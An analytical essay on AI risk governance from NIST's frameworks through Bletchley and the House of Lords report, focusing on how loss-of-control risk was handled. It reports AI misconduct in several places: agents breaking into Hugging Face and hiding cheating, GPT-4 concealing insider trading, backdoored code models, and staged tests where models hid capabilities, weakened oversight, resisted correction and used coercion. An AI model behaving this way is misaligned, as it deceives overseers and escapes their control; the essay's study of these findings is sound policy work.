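NIST's definition of risk includes disasters, even very unlikely ones. It combines an event's probability with the magnitude of its consequences, and it counts harm to society, the environment and the planet. The electricity company should therefore list a regional blackout among its risks, however unlikely. The framework also covers design and development, so a company should use it on models it keeps in its own laboratory. Those would have included the internal OpenAI model behind the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face.

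NIST also made a small improvement to its definition of an AI system. The August draft used the OECD's phrase "human-defined objectives". NIST dropped "human-defined" from version 1.0, before the OECD did, so the definition more easily covers misaligned systems.

Between August and January, NIST added a warning about risks that nobody can measure. It wrote that being unable to measure them does not imply that a system "necessarily poses either a high or low risk". A company therefore can't treat a missing measurement as evidence of safety. The warning is balanced in that it claims no more than the evidence supports, and it is probably the framework's best sentence on uncertainty.

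The framework's wording is neutral about risks that cannot be measured, but its practical effect favors launching. A company that wants to launch a product will usually do so unless something stops it. NIST asks the company to record the risks it cannot measure and consider ways of tracking them, but does not ask it to delay the launch.

The framework also allows for systems that act against their designers' intentions, though it doesn't use the word "misalignment". NIST recommends real-time monitoring and the ability to shut down or modify systems that "deviate from intended or expected functionality". Those measures can handle a misaligned system as long as somebody notices the deviation and the system does nothing to prevent the shutdown. In January 2023 few companies had reason to doubt either condition. By 2026, agents at OpenAI had tried to hide their cheating, which gave people reason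 to doubt that somebody would notice.

Evidence is a more serious obstacle. NIST suggests estimating the likelihood of an effect from the system's expected use, past uses of similar systems, public incident reports, feedback from outsiders or "other data". Most of these sources concern past events. In its advice on safety, NIST likewise recommends documenting risks on the basis of "empirical evidence of incidents". An employee who followed all of this diligently could thoroughly document failures that have already happened, but would have to include an unprecedented failure under "other data", if at all.

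### When should development cease?

The sentence about stopping is the strongest in the framework, but NIST gives no test for when it applies. That depends largely on what it means for a catastrophic risk to be "present". If any chance of catastrophe is enough, the electricity company can never build its system, because nobody can rule out a blackout. If the catastrophe has to be likely or near, the phrase adds little to the words about imminent harm beside it. Most readers would choose a threshold between these two, but they would disagree about where it lies.

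A usable test would need a level of severity, a level of probability and a person with the authority to decide. NIST's 2012 guide could have supplied the level of severity, as the commenters suggested, but it would have needed changes. Its definition of catastrophic harm, which Schuett and Anderljung quoted, includes major financial loss to a single organization as well as loss of life. By that standard, many ordinary business failures would be catastrophes, and companies would soon stop taking the sentence seriously.

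NIST lets each organization set its own risk tolerance wherever no law or industry rule sets a limit, so the decision is the organization's. This is reasonable for most risks, since a hospital and a film studio need different limits. But a stopping rule that depends on what a developer finds unacceptable will constrain cautious developers most, because a developer that is comfortable with a large risk has no reason under the rule to stop.

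NIST partly acknowledged the problem, writing that where people have not resolved how much risk is tolerable, there may be situations in which a risk framework is "not yet readily applicable". Catastrophic risk from advanced AI looks like one of those situations, but NIST did not say what a developer should use in the meantime.

Version 1.0 also contains a passage on priorities that the same part of the August draft lacked. NIST suggests that systems "designed to interact only with computational systems" and trained on non-sensitive data, such as readings from the physical environment, may call for lower initial priority. This is a sensible first sort for a company with dozens of AI systems and a small risk team, since software that screens job applicants probably deserves attention before software that schedules backups.

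The electricity company's system would meet both conditions if it learned only from weather and voltage readings and sent commands only to computerized switches. It would never interact with people, but it could cut off power to a hospital. NIST recognized this problem and added that organizations should keep reassessing such systems because they "can have downstream safety or social implications". In the same paragraph, it called for higher initial priority where a system's outputs affect people even indirectly, and a careful reader would apply this to the hospital.

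The qualification at the end makes the passage defensible, but the rule of thumb is still a poor guide to agents because it sorts systems by whether they deal with people, not by what they can do. The agents that broke into Hugging Face dealt mainly with other computers and did not need to talk to anybody to cause trouble. NIST's passage probably would not have lowered their priority, though, since language models learn from text full of personal information.

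### Ranking a disaster against a nuisance

Some invented figures show how much the method depends on the numbers people put into it. Suppose the electricity company expects two main risks in the coming year. There is a 10% chance that its AI system will damage equipment worth $5 million, and a 1 in 10,000 chance that it will cause a blackout costing the region $10 billion. Multiplying probability by loss gives the expected cost:

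- Equipment damage: 0.1 × $5 million = $500,000
- Blackout: 0.0001 × $10 billion = $1 million

The blackout ranks first, as Baum's formula was meant to ensure. If another engineer puts the chance of a blackout at 1 in 1,000,000, its expected cost falls to $10,000, one-fiftieth of the figure for equipment damage, and it ranks below equipment damage. The order switches at 1 in 20,000, where both risks have an expected cost of $500,000.

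The company has no good way to find out which side of that line it is on. A standard statistical rule is that if something has not failed in N independent trials, its failure rate is below about 3/N, with 95% confidence. To show that the yearly chance of a blackout is below 1 in 20,000, the company would need about 60,000 years of operation without a blackout. Engineers can simulate that many years, but only with the causes of failure they thought to include. The ranking therefore depends on a number that nobody can measure, and a manager who doesn't want to spend money on preventing blackouts can usually find an expert who gives a lower estimate.

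Baum's other suggestion is more useful here. The company can check whether the system is able to switch many lines at once, whether a person has to approve large changes, and how quickly operators can disconnect it. These checks help it judge how likely and how bad a blackout would be, even though they don't produce a probability. NIST allows this approach because it accepts qualitative methods as well as numbers.

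Agreeing on the probability of a blackout would not settle which risk ranks higher, because most of the loss would fall on people outside the company. Suppose the company would go bankrupt after losing $200 million. Households, businesses and hospitals would bear the remaining $9.8 billion. If the company counts only its own losses, a 1 in 10,000 chance of a blackout has an expected cost of $20,000, and the damaged equipment ranks far above the blackout. Under NIST's definition of harm, the company should count the full $10 billion. The Avanade reviewer warned that using a corporate risk register would lead it to count only the $200 million.

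The people who would bear the loss have little say in the decision. NIST asks organizations to collect feedback from outsiders and to consult affected communities about their assessments. But it asks for that consultation "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so a company with a high tolerance for risk can decide it needs to consult fewer of the people exposed to that risk.

The electricity company may also count the system's benefits. If the system saves it $3 million a year, that exceeds the blackout's expected cost of $1 million, and the project looks worthwhile. NIST's March 2022 draft listed as an outcome that a system's benefits "outweigh the risks". In April, the Future of Life Institute asked NIST to tell organizations not to net gains against losses, and to require them to document how they weighed the two. In version 1.0, NIST removed the line about outweighing risks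 and asked organizations to document potential benefits and potential costs separately. It did not add a rule against netting, so the company can still subtract its customers' possible losses from its own savings and decide to proceed.

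## Extinction risk enters official speech, 2023 to early 2024

In November 2022, two months before NIST published its framework, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that could answer questions and write prose or code. Millions of people tried it within weeks. Officials had mostly treated losing control of AI as a problem for the distant future, but over the next year heads of government began raising it in major speeches.

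On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories listed in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) include the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The head of Anthropic also signed, but Meta's executives did not, as the organizers noted in *Statement on AI Extinction*. The organizers hoped to bring the risk "further into the overton window", the range of opinions people can voice without seeming extreme. They wrote in a preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), that voicing concerns about AI's most severe risks could be difficult.

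The sentence has 22 words and gives no probability, date, cause or remedy. One signatory could have been thinking of a terrorist with an engineered virus, and another of a system that nobody could switch off. This made it easy for people who disagreed to sign together, and for politicians to quote the sentence in support of policies they already had.

The list of signatories weakened an argument from 2016, when the White House's science council relied on what it called a consensus of private-sector experts that general AI was decades away. The heads of the leading companies were now warning about extinction. Those companies had a commercial reason to make their products sound powerful, but that doesn't explain why Bengio, a university professor, or Hinton, who had just left Google, signed.

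### A white paper and three speeches

In March 2023, two months before the statement, the British government published its "pro-innovation approach to AI regulation", according to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024). The government gave existing regulators principles on safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and redress, but did not put them into law. Each regulator would apply the principles in its own sector, and a central team would coordinate the work and look for gaps.

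The white paper's approach suits a medical device or a lending algorithm, because each already has a regulator. A general-purpose language model doesn't belong to any one sector, and no British regulator was responsible for what one might do inside its developer's laboratory. The approach could therefore fail to cover loss of control even if every regulator followed it carefully.

In the *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*, on 13 September, the president of the European Commission read the full statement on extinction risk to the European Parliament. She added that AI was moving faster than even its developers had anticipated. She asked lawmakers to finish the EU's AI Act, proposed a global panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and offered AI start-ups time on Europe's supercomputers. Only the panel looks like a response to the warning.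 The Commission had proposed the AI Act two years before the statement appeared, and supercomputer time would help companies build more capable systems.

Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, raised the risk of extinction in a speech on 26 October, a week before he hosted an AI summit at Bletchley Park. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) began with weapons, terrorism and crime, and ended with the "most unlikely but extreme cases", in which humanity could "lose control of AI completely". He quoted the extinction statement, then told people not to lose sleep over the risk. He said "I don't want to be alarmist" and noted that some experts thought it would never happen.

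Sunak argued that leaders had a responsibility to act, however unlikely the risk was, because the consequences would be so serious. Most officials before him had treated doubt about the risk as a reason to set it aside. He also said companies should not be left "marking their own homework".

But Sunak proposed testing models without regulating them. "The UK's answer is not to rush to regulate", he said, asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Government testers might find that a model is dangerous, but without a law they can only ask its developer to hold it back. Sunak also said his goal was to ensure that systems were safe "before they are released", which does not cover internal models like the one behind the Hugging Face intrusion.

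Heale (2023), in *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*, suggested "Dr Doom" as a nickname for the prime minister at certain points in the speech. Sunak had called the risk unlikely and disputed, and had said people need not lose sleep over it, so even a heavily qualified warning could apparently attract the label.

US Vice President Kamala Harris spoke at the American embassy in London on 1 November, the day the summit opened. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023), she used "existential" in two senses. She first applied it to threats to humanity as a whole, such as AI-enabled cyberattacks and AI-designed bioweapons. She then described an elderly man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit images, and a father wrongly imprisoned after biased facial recognition.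 She asked whether these harms were not existential for the people who suffered them. She concluded that AI safety had to address "the full spectrum of AI risk".

Harris was right that a government owes these people protection whatever the odds of extinction. Harms like theirs were already occurring, so officials did not need a forecast to act on them. But ruining one person's life is a smaller harm than ending everyone's, and using one word for both makes them harder to compare.

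Harris's spectrum also left out AI systems acting against their developers' intentions. Both of her threats to humanity involved people misusing AI. She was firmer than Sunak about regulation, though. She called the companies' voluntary promises "an initial step" and asked Congress to pass laws, arguing that without strong oversight some companies would put profit first.

### What the governments signed

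Harris had been promoting Executive Order 14110, which President Biden had signed on 30 October and which did cover loss of control. The order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), opens by describing AI as having "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril". It attributes fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation to "irresponsible use", which puts the fault with people.

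The later definition of a "dual-use foundation model" in Biden's executive order is broader. It gives three examples of the serious risks such a model could pose: helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control or oversight through deception. Companies had to tell the government about their training plans and safety tests for these models. This duty began before release, so it could have covered a model that a company kept for itself. In the interim, it applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, probably more than any model had used at the time. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

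Also on 30 October, the G7 group of large advanced democracies published a voluntary code of conduct for developers, drawn up in talks called the Hiroshima Process. The G7 asked companies to look for risks including weapons, cyberattacks, bias, disinformation and threats to privacy. It also listed models that copy themselves or train other models, and events that set off a chain reaction across a whole city or sector. Self-copying is relevant to loss of control because switching off one computer does not stop a system that is also running elsewhere. The G7 let each company decide how thoroughly to check for these risks.

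In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023), 28 countries and the EU jointly recognized substantial risks from deliberate misuse and from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They also accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", but did not use the words "extinction" or "existential".

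The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration. In 2019, 52 experts advising the European Commission had been unable to agree on more than a footnote about general AI. The declaration was easier to accept because it stated that such risks "may arise" and that there was "potential" for harm. A government could sign it without believing that a catastrophe was likely, and had little to lose by doing so.

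The governments promised to identify and understand these risks and to act "as appropriate". They would build a shared scientific understanding, support a research network and meet again in 2024. Each would write its own policies, which could differ from the others'. They said developers of unusually powerful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including testing, and encouraged them to be open about their plans. But no government committed to passing a law or stopping a dangerous model, and "as appropriate" left each one free to decide that no action was needed.

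On the second day a smaller group discussed testing. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies, but not China. Bengio also agreed to lead a scientific review, which became the International AI Safety Report.

Britain and the United States each announced a new body to do the technical work. The British body began in April 2023 as a £100 million taskforce meant to speed up the country's AI capabilities and encourage the use of safe models. Ministers renamed it in September to emphasize risks from the most advanced systems, and in November turned it into the AI Safety Institute. Over the same months they disbanded two advisory groups with broader responsibilities, the AI Council and the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation.

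Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute to create standards for testing models. It became part of NIST, which had dropped alignment from its framework ten months earlier and now had a unit for studying the most advanced systems. Neither the US institute nor its UK counterpart could order a company to withhold a model.

### The summit's critics

Many critics thought Bletchley had neglected people AI was already harming. In an open letter to Sunak, more than 100 organizations and individuals, including trade unions and civil liberties groups, called the summit a missed opportunity. In *Government – and society – must be ready to adapt to artificial intelligence*, Gill and Shepley (2023) argued that Britain also had to prepare at home. The Open Data Institute, a British nonprofit, told the Lords committee that large technology companies had largely shaped the summit's narrow view of risk.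 Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, told the committee that safety mattered but that the government had gone into "the tunnel of safety and security risks".

The governments at Bletchley mentioned housing, employment, health and justice in their declaration, and called fairness, privacy and bias "critically important". But their agenda for further work was about frontier models, and offered little help to, for example, a worker rejected by a biased hiring program.

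Other critics thought governments were doing too little about the future risks they had just acknowledged. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Lords committee that developers were adding safeguards afterwards when they should have been designing safe systems from the start. He pointed out that operators of nuclear plants have to show how likely a sudden catastrophic failure is, and that developers of language models could not do this. He also thought their safeguards were easy to defeat, since putting unintelligible text in front of a harmful question could be enough to make a model answer it.

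The summit's main practical achievement was more testing. If Russell was right, testing finished models would reveal some dangers without making the models much safer. That October, Bengio, Hinton and 22 other researchers had asked companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, but the governments at Bletchley set no such figure. A year later, Strasburger (2024), in *Large Language Models and Generative AI*, still complained to the House of Lords that development was advancing rapidly without meaningful regulation.

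These complaints are compatible. Governments could have required tests of both hiring software and frontier models, and at Bletchley they agreed to require neither. But the two groups of critics were competing for ministers' attention, and the Lords committee tried to settle that contest.

### The Lords' case for a middle course

The committee, chaired by Baroness Stowell, published its report on 2 February 2024 after hearing 41 expert witnesses. It called balancing innovation and risk a "Goldilocks problem". Its example of regulating too early was an 1865 law that required someone to walk in front of motor cars with a red flag. Its example of regulating too late was seat belts, which were invented in 1885 but not compulsory for British drivers until 1983. Both mistakes did harm, but Parliament could correct them. These examples are less helpful for thinking about a disaster that might leave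 nobody able to correct anything.

The committee concluded that the government was "not striking the right balance" and had moved too far towards "a narrow view of high-stakes AI safety". It wanted more attention to commercial opportunities, skills and near-term harms. Its argument was partly about safety, because people often learn to test models by building them. A country without a strong AI industry might end up with little expertise and little influence over other countries' rules.

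The complaint fits the government's speeches better than its budget. The government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, told the committee that the work had stayed balanced even though the public rhetoric had changed. In the official reply, the technology secretary (Donelan, 2024) put government investment in AI since 2014 at more than £3.5 billion. That included £1.5 billion for computing power and £100 million, less than 3% of the total, for the AI Safety Institute.

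The committee separated catastrophic risk from existential risk. Using the government's National Risk Register, it defined a catastrophe as an event that causes more than 1,000 British deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage. Its examples were a biological or chemical attack, a failure of critical infrastructure, and destructive cyber tools. It judged that such a catastrophe was unlikely within three years but could not be ruled out.

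The committee found no agreed warning signs for such a catastrophe. McLean said scientists understood the indicators for pandemics but had not worked them out for AI. The committee called this an "intelligence blind spot" and asked the AI Safety Institute to publish possible routes to catastrophe, with warning signs for each. It also wanted mandatory tests for high-risk models, and thought it "naïve" to rely on voluntary commitments from a few firms. The committee's middle position was stricter than government policy on catastrophic risk.

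The section on cyber tools has held up well. The committee described agents that could move around the internet semi-autonomously, break into systems and use payment services. It wrote that such agents did not yet exist but that sudden advances were possible. Two and a half years later, within the committee's three-year window, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in fell far short of the committee's definition of a catastrophe, but agreed warning signs would have been useful for an event of this kind.

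The committee was more dismissive of existential risk, by which it meant a global threat to human life. It thought such an event was "almost certain" not to happen within three years and "highly likely" not to happen within a decade. In the summary, it called wider concerns about existential risk "exaggerated" and wrote that they "must not distract policymakers from more immediate priorities".

The evidence the committee reported was more mixed. Phil Blunsom, chief scientist at the AI company Cohere, did not see a strong existential risk from language models. Russell agreed that these models were not on the direct path to superintelligence, but called them a piece of the puzzle. He said they still could not make and carry out long-term plans, but he could not say with any certainty that researchers would need more than 20 years to fix such shortcomings. The committee also cited surveys in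 which industry respondents put the chance of human-level AI by 2035 at 10%.

The committee could reasonably conclude from this that experts disagreed and that an existential disaster was unlikely soon, but in the summary it went further and called such concerns "exaggerated". In the chapter on risk, it had written only that it hoped the concerns would decline as understanding grew, and that the government still had a duty to monitor them. The committee was also bolder about the benefits in the summary, where it wrote that language models "will introduce epoch-defining changes". In the first chapter it had called them only "likely" to do so. A minister who read only the summary would have been more confident about the technology and less worried about its worst outcomes than the chapters justified.

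The committee's forecasts are hard to turn into numbers. On the scale British intelligence analysts use for such phrases, "highly likely" means roughly 80 to 90%, so saying it was "highly likely" that no existential disaster would happen within ten years would leave a 10 to 20% chance of one. The committee probably meant much less than that, since it also called the risk a "remote chance", which is 5% or less on the same scale.

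Even a much smaller chance could matter. The committee cited an estimate that a biological extinction event could kill more than seven billion people. A 1 in 7 million chance of seven billion deaths has the same expected toll as an event that is sure to kill 1,000 people, which is roughly the committee's threshold for a catastrophe. Expected tolls can't set a government's priorities by themselves, because multiplying a guessed probability by an enormous number makes almost any frightening scenario look urgent. But the committee needed more than "unlikely this decade" to show that the concern was exaggerated.

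The committee also argued that talk of existential risk distracts people from present harms and from AI's opportunities. It took this argument from witnesses, including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and cited no measurement of the effect. Researchers later tested the idea in experiments. When the report came out, Stowell warned against missing a "potential AI goldrush" out of caution about "far-off and improbable risks", according to Burges Salmon's *Large language models and generative AI*.

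In the reply, dated 17 April 2024, Donelan wrote that the government took reducing AI risks very seriously, including risks that might be catastrophic. Its new risk register would cover catastrophic and immediate risks, and the AI Safety Institute's first evaluations would cover misuse, loss of control and harms to society. She expected the most capable systems to need binding rules eventually, but would not "rush to regulate" before officials understood the risks better. She neither accepted nor disputed the committee's view that existential concerns were exaggerated, and did not take up its request for published warning signs.

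After another exchange with Stowell, Donelan wrote again on 16 May, hoping to assure the committee that the government was "pursuing a balanced strategic approach". Sunak called a general election six days later, before ministers had proposed any binding rules for developers of the most capable models.

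## NIST applies an evidence test to generative AI, 2024 to January 2025

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 gave NIST 270 days to write a companion to its risk framework for generative AI, the kind that produces text, images, sound or video. NIST posted a draft on 29 April 2024 and asked for comments by early June. It lists about 80 submissions, including ones from OpenAI, Meta, the American Bankers Association, Queer in AI and several groups that study how people might lose control of AI. The final version followed in July, and its list of risks no longer mentioned misalignment.

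### Twelve risks and a rule about evidence

The finished document, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), has the same main title as the 2023 framework, so people usually call it by its subtitle, the Generative AI Profile. Like the framework, it is voluntary. NIST set out to describe risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, and settled on twelve:

1. Weapons: easier access to information or design capabilities for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
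2. Confabulation: false content that a model presents with confidence
3. Dangerous, violent or hateful content
4. Data privacy: leaks and unauthorized use of personal information
5. Environmental impacts of the computing
6. Harmful bias, and output that is too uniform
7. Human-AI configuration: ways people go wrong when they work with AI, such as trusting it too much
8. Information integrity: false or misleading content on a large scale
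9. Information security: easier hacking, and attacks on AI systems themselves
10. Intellectual property
11. Obscene, degrading or abusive content, including sexual images of children
12. Value chain: data and components from suppliers that nobody vetted properly

Many of these problems were familiar by 2024. For instance, a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon had briefly pushed down the stock market, and investigators had found hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse in common training datasets.

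NIST wrote that it had concentrated on "risks for which there is an existing empirical evidence base". This excluded, for example, "speculative risks" that might arise in "more advanced, future" systems. It expected to add risks in later revisions as evidence for them appeared.

The example confuses when a risk arises with how much evidence there is for it. A risk from today's systems may be unstudied, while researchers can collect evidence about future systems by testing early versions and measuring trends. A risk isn't speculative just because it will be worse in a later model.

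The public working group that advised NIST considered only governance, the origin of content, testing before release and the disclosure of incidents. NIST wrote that its suggested actions mainly address those subjects, so a risk could satisfy the evidence rule and still receive little practical advice.

### What changed between April and July

The April draft put misalignment under Human-AI Configuration. The National Law Review's *NIST Updates AI RMF as Mandated by the White House Executive Order* (2024) reproduces the definition, which included "misalignment or mis-specification of goals" and "deceptive or obfuscating behaviors by AI systems". The definition also included over-reliance, emotional attachment to chatbots, and deliberate misuse by people.

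In *Comments on NIST's Draft Profile on Generative AI*, Murray, Schuett and colleagues (2024), writing from the Centre for the Governance of AI, objected that the heading covered both people's aversion to automation and models' capacity to deceive, which do different harm and need different remedies. A nurse who trusts a chatbot too much may need training, but training the nurse does nothing about a model that pursues the wrong goal. Murray and colleagues asked NIST to list loss of control, accidents, and persuasion and deception as separate risks.

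MIRI's *Comments on NIST AI 600-1, AI RMF* (2024) made the most detailed proposal, which was to split the Human-AI Configuration category in two. The existing category would keep aversion to algorithms, over-reliance, inappropriate anthropomorphism and emotional entanglement. A new Misalignment category would cover wrongly specified goals, deception, manipulation, power-seeking, and the release of agents without adequate safeguards. MIRI argued that these risks need their own tests and precautions, and that they can arise even when no human is interacting with the system.

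NIST's final definition of Human-AI Configuration matches MIRI's shorter version almost item for item. NIST removed misalignment and deceptive behavior from the definition, as MIRI had suggested, but did not create the category meant for them. The wording alone can't show whether MIRI's comment prompted the change. The evidence rule may explain why the category is missing, but the passage setting out the rule doesn't mention misalignment.

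NIST also removed deliberate misuse from the definition, but mentioned it elsewhere in a general passage about sources of risk. There NIST acknowledged that some risks arise from a model's design, training or operation, which is broad enough to include misalignment without naming it. NIST kept a little of the material on deception under confabulation, noting that a language model might falsely claim to be human. But all the mistakes in the final Human-AI Configuration category are human ones, such as trusting the system too much or too little. Nothing in the definition would prompt a developer to ask whether the system was pursuing the right goal.

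The Center for AI Policy's *What's Missing from NIST's New Guidance on Generative AI* had criticized the draft even though the draft still mentioned misalignment. The center, an advocacy group, wanted NIST to name "takeover risk", in which AI systems permanently escape human control, and to cover AI agents. It argued that a model that can write an essay can also write a strategic plan, and it expected agents to become as common as chatbots within a few years.

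### The weapons entry

NIST began its entry on weapons with the words "In the future" and wrote that generative AI may help malicious people obtain or design weapons. It then cited recent studies in which language models gave "minimal assistance beyond traditional search engine queries". NIST acknowledged that some of the capabilities it described were beyond existing tools, and recommended continued monitoring. Between April and July, it had widened the category from information about weapons to include the ability to design them.

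This is a careful and fair account of an uncertain risk. But it is hard to reconcile with the rule two pages earlier, because none of three possible readings of "existing empirical evidence base" would include weapons and exclude misalignment. If the phrase means that somebody has already suffered the harm, neither risk qualified, since there was no known attack with an AI-designed weapon and no known loss of control. If it means that current models have done the dangerous thing in tests, researchers had already seen models deceive people in experiments, while the weapons studies mostly found no such danger. If it means only that researchers have run experiments on the subject, both risks qualified.

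Murray and colleagues had cited some of the deception experiments in their May comments. In one, from 2023, Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues had GPT-4 play a trader at a simulated investment firm. The model traded on an inside tip and then hid the real reason for the trade from its manager. In another, from January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behavior.

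Neither experiment shows that a commercial chatbot will act against its users. Scheurer's team put the simulated trader under pressure, and Hubinger's team deliberately trained its models to behave badly. But a study in which volunteers plan an imaginary attack with a chatbot's help is also artificial.

A better argument for treating weapons differently is that people have already used chemical and biological weapons, so the main uncertainty is how much a model would help someone do so. Predicting loss of control also requires guessing what goals a system would have, whether it could get around its operators, and how far it would pursue those goals. This difference could justify a longer or more confident entry on weapons, but it doesn't justify the rule as NIST wrote it, which mentions neither precedent nor the number of uncertain steps.

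NIST was also flexible with other entries. It included environmental impacts while noting that there was no agreed method for estimating them, and it warned of disinformation from future models trained on new kinds of data. This flexibility was sensible, but it means the rule doesn't describe how NIST chose its twelve risks.

### The AI Safety Institute's drafts on misuse

Also in July 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, NIST's new unit for advanced models, published a first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). This guidance for developers addresses the risk that people will deliberately use powerful general-purpose models to cause harm.

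Under this guidance, a developer starts by writing threat profiles. Each one describes a dangerous capability, a person or group who might exploit it, and what they might do with it. For example, a profile might describe an amateur who wants to make a toxin. The developer then estimates how much the model would help that person or group compared with tools they already have, and decides how much risk would be unacceptable. It protects the model from theft, tests it, and releases it only once the misuse risk is adequately controlled. After release, it watches for misuse and tells the public how it manages the risk.

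The institute advised developers to start this work before a model exists by predicting its capabilities from those of similar models already tested, and to record how uncertain the prediction is. If the prediction leaves open a significant risk, the developer can measure the model's capabilities at intervals during development. By contrast, another part of NIST set aside speculative risks from future systems that same month.

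But the institute applied this method only to misuse. In a footnote, it quoted the executive order's full definition of a dual-use foundation model, including the example about evading human control. The Generative AI Profile quotes the definition but stops before the examples. The institute's own list of misuse risks included models that "aid deception and obfuscation", which changes the risk from a model evading control to a model helping a human user. Six months later, even that phrase was missing from the corresponding list.

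A misaligned agent doesn't fit a threat profile because there is no malicious person to list as the threat actor. A resourceful developer could list the model itself and would probably learn something from it. Some of the safeguards would also help, since a developer that measures hacking ability knows more about what an agent could do without permission. But the guidance gives developers no reason to check whether the system would use that ability without being asked.

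The second draft of NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), released in January, explicitly excludes "accidental AI harms to public safety" in a footnote. The institute added appendices on chemical, biological and cyber misuse, and described what cloud companies, app stores and others could do. It also limited the guidance to marginal risk, the extra misuse risk that a model introduces.

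Suppose 1 in 100 people who try to make a toxin succeed with textbooks and a search engine, and 2 in 100 succeed if they also have a chatbot. The chatbot's marginal risk is the extra 1 in 100. Measuring marginal risk is a good test for misuse because it keeps people from blaming a model for what a library already makes possible. It does much less to reduce estimates of the risk of losing control of an AI system, because that risk doesn't exist without the system.

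Several commenters on the first draft had asked for a broader scope. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Response to US AISI RFC* (2024) encouraged the institute to write guidance on risks other than misuse, but called for evidence of marginal risk before anyone discouraged the open release of models. Princeton CITP, a technology policy center, argued that many of the most significant threats would come from agents rather than from models on their own. Schuett, Williams and colleagues, whose comments share the draft's title, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, thought that few models, if any, posed serious risks at the time, but wanted developers to consider agents when monitoring models after release. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, said NIST had adopted many of its recommendations in the second draft.

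The guidance was still a draft when President Trump rescinded the executive order behind it. The institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, continued the numbered series on other subjects. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues), for instance, covers systems already in use.

### Should a risk need evidence to get on the list?

In its first draft, the institute gave a good reason for wanting evidence. Accurate measurement helps people tell which harms are realistic and which precautions are worth taking. Cheap early tests may suggest a dangerous capability that more rigorous tests then fail to confirm. A company that acted on every alarming early result would waste money and might neglect a problem that was already hurting its customers.

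NIST may also have left out misalignment to protect the framework's credibility. The framework is voluntary, so NIST can't make a bank use it, and a risk manager who found machine takeover listed next to data privacy might take the whole document less seriously. But the list already included nuclear weapons, and a short, qualified entry on misalignment might not have put off more readers.

Companies also need advice they can use. The SIIA (2024), a trade association for the software and information industry, counted more than 315 actions that NIST had marked as "foundational" in the April draft, meaning the minimum a company should do. It warned that the full set would burden smaller companies. Murray and colleagues wanted NIST to list more risks, but they also thought the list of actions was too long and proposed marking a smaller core.

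The SIIA would have preferred NIST to sort the risks under the framework's existing headings for trustworthy AI. The SIIA's sample table listed Human-AI Configuration under explainability and fairness but not safety. A company using that table to look for safety problems could have missed misalignment, even though the draft still mentioned it. In the final version, NIST linked each risk to the framework's headings and included safety among those for Human-AI Configuration.

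The main argument against an evidence threshold is that waiting for evidence is safe only if it leaves enough time to respond before the harm occurs. With biased hiring software, there is often enough time to protect later applicants, because harm to the first ones provides evidence. For an irreversible harm, the evidence has to come from experiments, near misses or reasoning.

MIRI relied on this argument in its comment. It accepted that current systems lacked many of the capabilities that would make misalignment a serious danger, but expected the danger to grow with those capabilities. It acknowledged that the risks "may seem speculative" but pointed out that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were monitoring them. It also asked NIST to tell companies not to assume that a risk is small because it is hard to measure, which was almost the same point NIST had made in its 2023 framework.

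An evidence threshold can also slow the search for evidence, because a risk left off the list gets less testing and continues to look speculative. The tests did exist, and Apollo Research, a start-up that evaluates AI models, had told NIST in an earlier submission that it specialized in detecting "evasion of human control through deception or obfuscation".

The amount of evidence needed to act on a risk should depend on the action. Halting a product for a year is expensive and calls for strong evidence. Adding a paragraph to a voluntary document and suggesting a few tests takes little effort, so modest evidence should be enough. NIST follows this principle in its entry on weapons, where it explains why the danger might grow, acknowledges that studies had found little effect so far, and recommends monitoring. It could have written the same kind of entry about misalignment in July 2024, using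 experiments that commenters had already sent it.

### Later findings on misalignment

Researchers have since found much more evidence of the kind NIST's rule required. Musheno, in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, summarizes staged tests in which models hid capabilities, weakened oversight, resisted correction and used coercion to reach their goals, but notes that studies had not shown that models in public use have lasting objectives incompatible with human control. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, concluded that deception by AI systems "has moved from speculation to empirical reality". The survey defines deception by its effects, as behavior that misleads others and serves the system's objectives, so researchers don't need to show that a model intended to deceive. This makes deception easier to establish, but the definition is sensible for a risk framework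 because a company can observe effects but not intentions.

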